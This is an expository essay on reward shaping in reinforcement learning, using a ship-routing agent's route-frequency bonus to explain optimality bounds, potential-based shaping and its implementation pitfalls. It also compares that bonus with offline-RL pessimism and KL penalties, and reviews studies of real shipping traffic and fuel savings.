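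Wu and colleagues have already proved this result for a penalty between 0 and a maximum, and describe the method as standard. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) has a similar lemma, in which the loss is at most twice the largest difference between two rewards, divided by 1 − γ. For a bonus between 0 and 0.5, the lemma limits the loss to 100. If the designer first subtracts 0.25 from the bonus at every step, the largest difference is 0.25 and the limit falls to 50, the same as above.

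Subtracting a constant is harmless only in a task that never ends. When episodes end, a constant penalty per step encourages the agent to finish early, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a constant bonus encourages it to stay. A bonus of 0.5 at every step has a range of zero, so someone who applied the formula carelessly would conclude that no loss is possible, even though such a bonus can make a ship stay at sea. Counting the shaping reward after an episode ends as 0, and including that 0 in the range from a to b, prevents this mistake. The ship agent's bonus already starts at 0, so its range includes it.

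With a range of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If episodes last at most 100 steps, it falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 31.7. On the probability reading, where the bonus is at most 0.139, the limits are about 13.9 and 8.8. The step penalties on a 100-step voyage come to 63.4 after discounting, so on the count reading the theorem allows a loss of half that amount, which is more than most people would expect from a soft preference. The guarantee is even weaker for an agent that discounts less, since at γ = 0.999 the limit without a cap on episode length is 500.

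The limit describes a worst case, and actual losses can be far smaller. To lose nearly 50, the agent has to switch from a policy that never receives the bonus to one that receives all of it at every step, and the old policy's task return has to be higher by almost as much as the bonus adds. Suppose one endless lane gives a task reward of 0.49 per step and no bonus, while another gives no task reward and a bonus of 0.5. The agent takes the second lane, gaining 0.01 per step in total reward but losing 49 in task return. Because such a case is possible, no one can lower the general limit without knowing more about the task.

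Real routes to the same port are less extreme because they often share water near both ends, where they earn the same bonuses. The inequality in the middle of the proof limits the loss to the extra shaping reward that the new policy collects over the old one, so these shared bonuses cancel. A designer who has both policies can measure that difference directly and get a much tighter limit.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how loose the general limit can be. In a small grid game, their agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They added a penalty based on its distance from the target, although an agent sometimes has to move away from a goal to reach a door. With a weight of 0.01 on the penalty, the agents succeeded 98% of the time after two million training steps, compared with 90.5% without it, averaged over three runs each. In their public code, the penalty can approach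 6.9 before weighting, or 0.069 after it. At γ = 0.99, the theorem would therefore allow a loss of up to 6.9 in a game that pays at most 1 for success, so the limit ruled out nothing. The penalty still seems to have helped, although three runs are few.

### When the best policy survives

The same reasoning shows that the best policy for the task stays best after the bonus is added if its lead over every other policy is larger than any advantage the bonus could give that policy. A lead of more than (b − a)/(1 − γ) is always enough.

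Wu and colleagues state the condition for single actions. In every state, the best action must beat each alternative by more than the largest total penalty, assuming that the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. They compare actions because a policy can choose actions at random. A policy that takes the second-best action once in a million steps earns almost as much as the best policy, so there may be no clear gap between the best policy and the next one, even when the best action is clearly better than the second-best.

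In the two-route example without discounting, the quiet route scores ck more than the busy route on the task, and the busy route gains f(L + k) from the bonus. The quiet route remains better if ck is larger than f(L + k), which is the same break-even condition as before. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, a direct passage would still score higher than a busy route around a large island if the busy route were more than twice as long.

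In open water on a hexagonal grid, a ship can usually choose among many routes of the same length, and many more that are a step or two longer, so the gap between the best route and the next is usually only 0 or 1. A bonus of 0.5 per step, by comparison, can total 50 over a 100-step route. When two routes tie, even the smallest bonus decides between them.

The bonus can be harmless even when the gap is small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the shortest route already runs through the busiest lanes, the bonus only reinforces a good choice. But to rely on the condition, a designer has to know the gap in advance, which requires first finding the best routes under the task reward.

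## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus that only breaks ties on one chart can lengthen the route on another, so a designer who just wants faster learning needs a kind of term that is safe on every chart. Ng, Harada and Russell described one in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. After each move, the agent receives the discounted change in potential:

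F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it reaches. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R, whatever Φ the designer picks. A bad Φ can slow training, but it can't make a worse route optimal.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a voyage passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

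[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the ship enters that state and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same happens to every state in the middle of the voyage, so only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to 0, and so does γᴺΦ(s_N) as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task with an end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the voyage starts. The agent doesn't choose its start, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. This also holds when currents push the ship about at random, because the total is −Φ(s₀) for every possible voyage and so has the same average under every policy.

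Such a term also preserves the gap between a good policy and the best one. A policy that scores 3 points below the best under R + F scores exactly 3 points below it under R.

The same cancellation would have kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle from profiting by riding in circles.

### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For any added term that isn't a difference of potentials, there is an environment in which it changes the best policy. The same term may still do no harm in many other environments. For instance, a bonus of 0.1 per busy step is safe on a chart where the best route is far shorter than any alternative.

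Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes another kind of term that leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that never end, one with the same average value for every action in every state. To check this condition, the designer has to know how the environment responds to each action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising, for each task, all the reward changes that preserve its optimal policies.

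In an endless task, adding a constant reward c at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this reward corresponds to a potential Φ of c/(γ − 1) in every state, because γΦ − Φ then equals c. When episodes end, the final state needs a potential of 0, so the constant reward no longer corresponds to this potential, and a constant bonus can make a ship stay at sea.

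### The route-frequency bonus as a potential

The ship agent's frequency term doesn't have the required form. It uses undirected edges, so sailing from cell A to cell B earns the same bonus as sailing back. If both bonuses came from a potential, γΦ(B) − Φ(A) would equal γΦ(A) − Φ(B), which requires Φ(A) = Φ(B). All connected cells would then have the same potential, and every move between them would earn the same bonus, giving the agent no reason to prefer busy lanes.

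To use traffic as a potential, a designer could attach it to cells:

Φ(cell) = κ · log(1 + visits)

Here "visits" is the number of past ships that entered the cell, and κ sets the strength of the term. A κ of 0.2 matches the division by 5 in the original bonus. In the earlier example, the quiet route takes 100 steps and the busy route takes 120, and there is no discounting. If 400 ships visited the start, 1,000 visited each cell on the busy route and 2 visited each cell on the quiet route, the potentials are 1.199 at the start, 1.382 on the busy route and 0.220 on the quiet route. The potential in port is 0, by the rule for final states.

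| Part of the voyage | Shaping reward, quiet route | Shaping reward, busy route |
|---|---|---|
| First move | −0.979 | +0.183 |
| All moves along the route | 0 | 0 |
| Last move, into port | −0.220 | −1.382 |
| Total | −1.199 | −1.199 |

The ship earns a larger shaping reward for entering the busy lane than for entering quiet water, but loses the difference when it leaves, so the shaping rewards have the same total on both routes. The step penalties total 100 on the quiet route and 120 on the busy one, so the quiet route is better by 20, as it would be without shaping. If κ were 20, every shaping reward would be a hundred times as large, but the two shaping totals would still be equal. They are also equal with γ = 0.99, although the ship then loses about 0.014 on each move along the busy lane.

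A potential therefore can't make the best policy favour busy lanes, however large κ is. Two routes of 100 steps remain tied even if one is busier. A designer who wants ships in busy lanes has to use a term that changes the best policy and accept the break-even detour that comes with it.

### How the guarantee is lost in practice

The proof needs every potential that the agent receives on entering a state to cancel when it leaves. Several ordinary programming choices prevent this.

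Leaving a non-zero potential in the state where an episode stops can change the best policy, because γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total reward. In Grześ's example, an agent can move to either of two final states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of 0, the agent earns 100 + 10γ in the first state and 1,000γ in the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

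Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the goals can also have unequal potentials. His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because the program reached its step limit. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The step limit matters for the ship agent, whose episodes end after five times as many moves as the shortest path needs. On a 20-step voyage, a ship that ran out of time in a busy cell would keep γ¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of that cell's potential. In the example above, that is about 0.5, a small reward for ending in a busy lane without arriving. Some programs, however, need to keep the last state's potential. When they cut an episode short, they add the agent's own estimate of what the rest would have earned. With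 shaping, that estimate already includes −Φ for the last state, and the potential cancels it.

Stored rewards cause trouble if the potential changes during training. Many agents keep past moves in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the parts of modern training systems where the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Suppose the designer adds a month of new traffic data and the potential of one cell rises from 1.0 to 1.4. If the program recomputes the rewards for entering the cell but keeps the old ones for leaving it, every passage through the cell earns an extra 0.4 before discounting, and the agent again has a reason to prefer busy water.

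Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential function can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same potential it received on arriving there. With a replay buffer, it is safe to store only the task reward and compute both potentials for each stored move from the current Φ. Multiplying all rewards by a fixed positive number is harmless, but a scale that drifts during training can make the potential on entry differ from the potential on exit. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues standardise the ship agent's rewards during training, so even a correct potential might not cancel exactly in their setup.

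### Progress without the discount factor

The ship agent's progress term comes close to potential form but omits γ. It pays 2(D − D′) for a move that takes the ship from D to D′ cells from port. The matching potential is Φ = −2D, which is 0 in port, and it gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = 2D − 2γD′

Subtracting this from the reward that the agent actually receives leaves

2(D − D′) − (2D − 2γD′) = −2(1 − γ)D′

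The progress term is therefore a correct shaping term plus an extra penalty at every step. With γ = 0.99, the extra penalty is 0.02 for each cell between the ship and port. It equals the agent's step penalty of 1 at 50 cells from port and is twice that at 100 cells.

Because the penalty grows with distance, extra steps far from port reduce the return more than extra steps near it. A busy route with a bonus of 0.5 could therefore have only 24 extra steps at the start of the voyage but any number just before the end. With a correct potential, the position of the extra steps would make no difference. According to Grześ, the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ, is safe only for particular transition probabilities. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) adds that the shaping term must use the same γ the agent learns with.

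Vaidheeswaran and colleagues recommend that future reward designs move towards potential-based shaping. However, correcting only the progress term could make never docking the best policy. For a ship starting 100 cells out, the corrected term adds 200 to the return whether or not the ship arrives. Leaving aside fuel, time and wind, only the step penalties and the frequency bonus would then affect which policy is best. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, circling endlessly would give a higher return than a quiet voyage of this length.

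The extra penalty prevents this in the present design because it subtracts up to 200 from the reward of a ship circling 100 cells from port. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the rest of the reward, which here includes a frequency bonus for busy lanes but nothing for arriving. To correct the progress term safely, the designers would also have to add a reward for docking or turn the frequency bonus into a potential.

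### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Another way to understand the theorem is through *Q-values*, which many agents use to choose actions. Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent moves its estimate after each step by a fraction α of the error:

error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

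Here r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections to their Q-values throughout training, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the shaped agent's error through its reward and the other agent's error through its starting values. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents rank the actions identically. They also behave identically under most common rules for choosing actions, which depend only on the differences between Q-values.

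A traffic potential therefore amounts to an initial guess that busy cells are worth more, which the agent corrects with enough experience. Wiewiora recommends that designers who keep Q-values in a table set the starting values and leave out the shaping rewards. Starting values are harder to choose for a neural network, so shaping may still be useful there. The proof covers Q-learning and related methods with a fixed potential, but not the ship agent's algorithm, PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

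The equivalence also means that potentials can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if Q-values start too low, the time an agent takes to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values in an environment without randomness, it grows only polynomially. According to earlier work cited in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), how fast agents learn when they usually take their highest-rated action and occasionally a random one depends on how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential.

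### A failed conversion of arbitrary advice

Designers' rules of thumb are often about which moves to make ("stay in the lane") rather than how good each state is. In 2003 Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to state-action pairs, with the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This shaping lowers the value of each action by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action to recover the original ranking.

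Harutyunyan and three colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any advice into this form automatically. Their agent learns a second set of values, Φ, from the negative of the advice reward. Once Φ is learned, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward on average, so a term that looks potential-based rewards the agent for following the advice. They claimed that if Φ started at 0, the optimal policy would stay the same with nothing to add back.

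The two-route example gives a reason to doubt this. If the conversion reproduces a bonus of 0.5 per busy step, the agent again maximises the task reward plus that bonus, which can make a longer route the best one.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. Harutyunyan, who had led the earlier work, was a co-author. The original proof used the initial Φ₀(s, a), but at time t shaping lowers the value of an action by the current Φₜ(s, a). Setting Φ to 0 at the start doesn't help, because Φ moves away from 0 as soon as the agent learns the advice.

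They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that gave the agent 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the original conversion failed to learn the shortest route, even with more exploration. Agents that added the current Φ back learned it. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, so the fault couldn't have shown up in them.

When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Positive advice makes Φ negative, and the values the agent adds back are more negative than the older ones that shaped its rewards, so the correction discourages the advised moves. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice to influence the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

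### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Another approach is to give the agent any bonus as usual and subtract it later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents this method, PBIM for short, for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. On the last step of the episode, PBIM subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected, scaled up to undo the discounting, so they contribute nothing to the return. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later.

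A generalised version called GRM offsets each bonus with a later deduction from the agent's reward, made after a fixed delay or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. Forbes and colleagues also proved that every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a GRM term.

They tested both in a small grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Their exploration bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode. With γ = 0.995, waiting one step lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, but a second visit to the same state earns 0.0125, so the agent can gain by waiting if the bonus is plain. The table shows the results at this setting after 10 million training steps. "Centred" versions subtract the average bonus from each bonus before the final settlement.

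| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Moves per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not centred | did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step, not centred | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The repaid bonuses clearly helped here, though the results seem to come from a single training run per method, spread over 16 parallel processes. The guarantee alone doesn't determine which of these methods works, since both versions of PBIM have it, yet one learned to reach the goal and the other almost never did. Even the successful version took 51 moves per episode when about 36 were enough.

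PBIM's final penalty is much larger in long episodes. If the ship collected 0.5 on every move of a 120-step voyage except the last, PBIM would subtract about 115 when it entered port. On a 500-step voyage, it would subtract about 7,500. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players go a long time between points. An agent trained with PBIM never scored, which the paper traces to the rapid growth of the final penalty. Agents trained with GRM scored less than agents with the plain curiosity bonus. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus faded out.

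A new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would mislead the agent. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If a move is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the move worse overall. If a move is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the move stays at least as good overall.

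The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based guarantees don't allow. This doesn't contradict the 1999 result, because ADOPS uses information about the particular task. ADOPS still doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to prefer busy lanes, because its ideal form keeps equally good routes tied.

In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus over 20 runs each. The difference was statistically significant only for the version that phased in the corrections gradually (p = 0.038). The proof assumes the agent's value estimates are correct, which they aren't early in training, and the gradual version was meant to allow for that.

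### What an agent learns in limited time

The theorem is about which policies are optimal. An agent that trains for a limited time may never find an optimal policy, and shaping affects what it explores.

A good potential can speed up learning a great deal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell tested agents on a grid where each move had an 80% chance of going as intended. Their potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps left, which is close to the best achievable return from each state. Agents learned faster with this potential, and also with one half as large.

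If the potential equals the best achievable return exactly, an optimal move earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other move earns less. Müller and Kudenko found that even this potential can fail to guide an agent whose Q-values start too high or too low. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose Q-values all started at 0 learned a short route quickly, and a start of 0.01 worked better still. Agents that started at 1 or −1 hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. When the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps many times, before it can tell which are good. When they are too low, the first poor action it tries can look better than those it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps repeating that action.

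Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential by a constant that compensates for the starting values and the ordinary step reward. The shift exposed a problem with setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, their formula lowers every potential by 20 except in final states. The last move of an episode then earns an extra 20, even if the episode ends only because it reached the 250-step limit. Some agents got stuck heading back to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Runs with the recommended shift either converged very quickly or failed to converge within 250,000 steps. With unlimited training, the agents in the failed runs would eventually have found the goal often enough to recover.

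A traffic potential could have a similar effect on a ship. Early in training, it rewards the agent for entering busy lanes, so the agent is likely to explore them first and learn to reach port that way. It may rarely try the quiet passage, and do badly there at first for lack of practice. The learning rate also falls by a factor of 70 during training, so if the agent discovers a better route late, each update changes the policy less. If training ends too soon, the ship will keep to the busy lanes even though the quiet passage has the higher return with or without the shaping term.

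## What past traffic is evidence of

A ship that keeps to the busy lanes loses task reward whenever a quiet passage would earn more. The busy lanes may still be the right choice if earlier captains avoided the passage for a reason the reward leaves out. Whether a route-frequency bonus makes sense therefore depends on why the lanes are busy.

### Reasons to follow other ships

Earlier captains may have known of hazards that the agent's map lacks, such as an uncharted rock. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues treat well-used cells as probably safe for this reason. Each safe crossing is some evidence that a cell is free of hazards. If every crossing has the same independent chance of an accident, n crossings without one rule out, with 95% confidence, any chance above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 78% after 2 crossings, 22% after 12, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. If "edge weight" means a count,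 the ship agent's bonus reaches its cap at the twelfth crossing, when the crossings alone can't rule out a one-in-five risk. Charts and soundings make the real risk far lower, but where the charts are good the agent needs the bonus less.

An absence of ships is much weaker evidence of danger than their presence is of safety. Most unused water is probably unused because it isn't on the way to anywhere. Suppose that 5% of cells hide a hazard, that ships avoid all of these, and that they also have no reason to enter 80% of the safe cells. Then only about 6% of the unused cells are hazardous, barely more than the 5% among all cells. A frequency bonus makes every unused cell less attractive than the lanes, although about 94% of them are safe.

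Traffic can also make outcomes easier to predict. After a thousand ships have crossed a strait, an operator knows how long the crossing takes and how much fuel it uses. A strait that two ships have tried may be just as good on average, but two voyages give a poor estimate. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about less-travelled routes only if the agent's estimates come from past voyages. In MariNav, distance, wind and fuel use come from a map, weather records and a formula, and none of these is more accurate where more ships sail.

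In some places a lane is safe because ships follow a convention. A traffic separation scheme is a set of one-way shipping lanes. Pham and colleagues describe through traffic in the Singapore Strait following such lanes at cruising speed while other ships join, leave or cross them. A ship going the wrong way is a danger even in deep water, because other crews expect it to follow the convention. It should follow the lane even if a lane a mile further north would have worked just as well.

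Such a convention depends on direction, which the ship agent's traffic graph ignores. But authorities usually publish these schemes, so a designer can write the rule into the agent instead of inferring it from tracks. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Ship Voyage Planning Optimization Method* (2025), from Sejong University, takes this approach for a voyage between the Korean ports of Gwangyang and Busan, in which the agent must avoid prohibited crossing angles near the separation lanes.

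### Reasons to distrust the record

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues explain that real voyages score badly on their reward because other ships had different cargoes, schedules and rules. In *Physics-informed offline reinforcement learning eliminates catastrophic fuel waste in maritime routing*, Bora, Chalfant and Chryssostomidis (2026) used 8,149 transits by cargo ships in the Gulf of Mexico to estimate how waves, wind and currents change a ship's speed. Their model explained only 2% of the variation, and they attribute most of the rest to operators' decisions about throttle, schedule and loading. An agent that copies recorded behaviour therefore copies many decisions that had little to do with waves, wind or currents.

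Captains also had less information than a planner has today, or at least less than a researcher has in hindsight. Mannarini, Carelli and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary Inter-comparison of AIS Data and Optimal Ship Tracks*, studied South Atlantic crossings on which rough seas could lie twelve days ahead. The wave forecasts they cite reach only five to seven and a half days. A captain with no forecast for the later days may sensibly choose a cautious route, and that track stays in the record long after forecasts improve.

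Records of past traffic cover only the routes that ships took. Pham and colleagues note that historical data contain one outcome of each day's traffic decisions, whereas port planners want to know what would have happened if a ship had arrived later or approached by another route. Even for the recorded routes, a count of voyages doesn't measure how each one went. On the crossing from Mobile to Tampa, Bora and colleagues found four direct transits in five months of data. They estimate that the fastest ships emitted 105 to 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that another emitted 918 tonnes. A frequency bonus would credit the cells on the 918-tonne voyage as much as those on the others.

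Busy routes also have other ships that an agent must avoid. In Pham and colleagues' simulator, which includes other ships, agents that had learned from recorded voyages or by trial and error reached most destinations but collided in 20–45% of episodes. Adding a safety layer that forecasts encounters over a short horizon and adjusts the agent's moves cut collisions to 1–3%. The agents needed to respond to the ships around them, and a map of past traffic doesn't contain the information to do that.

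### Charging for uncertainty

If a designer prefers busy routes because their outcomes are better known, offline reinforcement learning offers a more exact tool than a bonus. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. It estimates each action's return from the record and would normally choose the action with the highest estimate. But estimates based on few visits are noisy, and the highest is often too high by chance.

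The remedy, called pessimism, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. The error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so in a task with a limited number of states and actions, the penalty is c/√n for an action that appears n times in the record. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. If c = 1 and the best route has 100 moves that each appear 100 times, the limit on this shortfall is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20. If each move appears 10,000 times, the limit is 2. The record therefore needs to cover one good route well and can omit the bad ones. If no ship ever took the best route, the guarantee is very weak.

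Counting visits is useless when states and actions vary continuously, because almost nothing repeats exactly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022) instead measured an action's unfamiliarity by how badly a neural network trained on the record reconstructed it. They used this measure as a curiosity bonus, which normally rewards unfamiliar actions, but subtracted it from the reward so that the agent avoided them. Their agent performed about as well as the best offline methods of the time on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

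Unlike a popularity bonus, an uncertainty penalty only adjusts the agent's estimate of how well a route works. If a thousand ships took a slow route, an agent with the penalty becomes confident that the route is slow, while the bonus would reward an agent for taking it anyway.

### The frequency reward inside a KL penalty

Another common way to hold an agent to past behaviour is a KL penalty, which designers also use in training language models. The penalty grows as the agent's action probabilities, π, move away from those of a reference policy, π_ref. Here π_ref(a) is the share of past ships that chose move a from the current cell. For a single decision, the agent maximises

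Σ π(a)Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

where Q(a) is the return it expects from move a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Splitting the logarithm gives

Σ π(a)[Q(a) + β log π_ref(a)] − β Σ π(a) log π(a)

The bracket now contains a reward of β log π_ref(a), a logarithmic bonus for route frequency. The last term, with its minus sign, is β times the policy's entropy, which is larger when the agent spreads its choices over several moves.

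To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that Q(a) + β log π_ref(a) equals β log π*(a) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. Over a whole voyage the solution has the same form, except that Q also has to include the penalties on later moves.

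Suppose that 99% of past ships took the busy branch of a fork and 1% took the quiet one. If both branches have the same Q, the agent takes the quiet branch 1% of the time. For the agent to choose it half the time, its expected return would have to be higher by β log 99, or about 4.6β. If no ship ever took the quiet branch, π_ref is 0, so π* is 0 too, however good the branch is. For moves missing from the record, a KL penalty based on raw frequencies therefore works like the ship agent's action mask. A designer can soften the penalty by giving every move a small minimum probability in the reference policy. With a minimum of one in a million, the log-frequency reward for an unrecorded move is −13.8β, which a large enough return can overcome.

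The ship agent's bonus can't rule anything out, since it ranges only from 0 to 0.139 under the probability interpretation. The table compares the three forms for a cell that 1,000 ships have left, with c and β both set to 1.

| Ships that made the move | Charge for uncertainty | Log-frequency reward in a KL penalty | Ship agent's bonus (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −∞ | 0 |
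| 1 | −1.00 | −6.91 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | −0.32 | −4.61 | 0.002 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −2.30 | 0.019 |
| 900 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.128 |

If there are ten times as many ships and each route keeps the same share of traffic, every uncertainty penalty shrinks by about two-thirds, while the other two columns stay the same. A designer can use this to check what a term stands for. A term included because quiet routes are poorly known should shrink as records accumulate.

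The probability form also fails to reward safe crossings in proportion to the evidence they provide. The first ten provide the most evidence about hidden rocks but add only 0.002 to the bonus, while an increase from 100 ships to 900 adds 0.109.

### Human records in two games

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. It then improved by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the imitating policy and extra rewards for following human opening strategies. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players. Agents trained without human data did far worse. StarCraft offers so many actions at each moment that an agent starting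 from scratch rarely finds a workable strategy by chance.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues report that it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't fully isolate the effect of the human data. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network played better within 24 hours of training.

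AlphaStar needed records of human games to find good behaviour. A routing agent doesn't need human examples for this, since Dijkstra's algorithm can search the whole traffic graph for the lowest-weight path. The case for human data in routing therefore has to rest on what people knew that the simulation leaves out. The rules of Go contain everything that decides a game, so human players knew nothing that AlphaGo Zero couldn't discover by playing. But captains knew about hidden rocks, cargo rules and other ships, and an agent can't learn about these by practising in a simulated sea that omits them.

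### Fuel savings over real voyages

If busy lanes reflected captains' knowledge well, they should be hard for a route optimiser to beat. Several studies report large fuel savings compared with real voyages, but a ship can also save fuel by slowing down. Fuel use per hour rises roughly with the cube of speed, so these savings are weak evidence about the lanes until the effect of speed is separated from that of the path.

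The Sejong researchers compared their agent with three real voyages to Busan and reported fuel savings of 69%, 26% and 13%. Dividing their fuel figures by their distances shows how much of each saving came from a shorter route and how much from burning less fuel per kilometre.

| Voyage from | Change in distance | Change in fuel per kilometre | Change in total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwangyang | −37% | −50% | −69% |
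| Vladivostok | −16% | −11% | −26% |
| Ningbo | −12.5% | −0.3% | −13% |

On the Ningbo voyage, the agent arrived within about 20 minutes of the real ship, and the shorter path accounts for nearly all of the saving. On the Vladivostok voyage, by the published times, its target arrival was more than 14 hours after the real ship's, so part of the saving probably comes from slower sailing. On the Gwangyang voyage, fuel per kilometre halved, which a shorter path can't explain, though speed, weather or an unusual real voyage might.

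The path savings need some caution too. The fuel figures for the agent's routes come from a model trained on one type of container ship. Only the Gwangyang voyage included the rules of a traffic separation scheme. The real ship from Ningbo sailed 131 kilometres further than the agent, possibly for reasons that the agent's reward omits.

The historical route from Ningbo was 14% longer than the agent's. Even the smaller version of the ship agent's bonus, 0.139 per step, offsets a detour of up to 16%. It would have kept the agent on the historical route if every move there earned that much and the shorter route earned no bonus.

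Mannarini and colleagues found real captains much closer to the optimum. They used software to compute the fastest routes for 43 voyages by bulk carriers between Buenos Aires and Port Elizabeth, in South Africa. The computed voyages were always faster than the real ones, by 4–14%, but most were within 5% of them in length. The researchers conclude that most of the captains had already optimised their routes in some way. The time savings may overstate the captains' mistakes, because the simulated ships never slowed down on purpose, as a real ship might to fit a schedule, and the software used reconstructed waves that nobody could have forecast at departure.

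A weaker source, the software vendor NAPA, reports a larger gap. Laaksonen (2020), in *Voyage Planning for MR Tankers*, replanned more than a year of transatlantic tanker voyages, keeping the same departure and arrival times and using only the forecasts available on each day. Fuel costs fell by 15.9%. According to Laaksonen, most ships take a default route except in extreme weather, which would mean that traffic counts reflect habit. But the replanned ships also ran their engines 5% slower on average. Under the cube law, this alone saves about 14%, which is most of the total. Calmer routes made some of that reduction possible. So did a steadier speed, which the planner could set because it was given the final arrival time at the start, information the captain didn't have.

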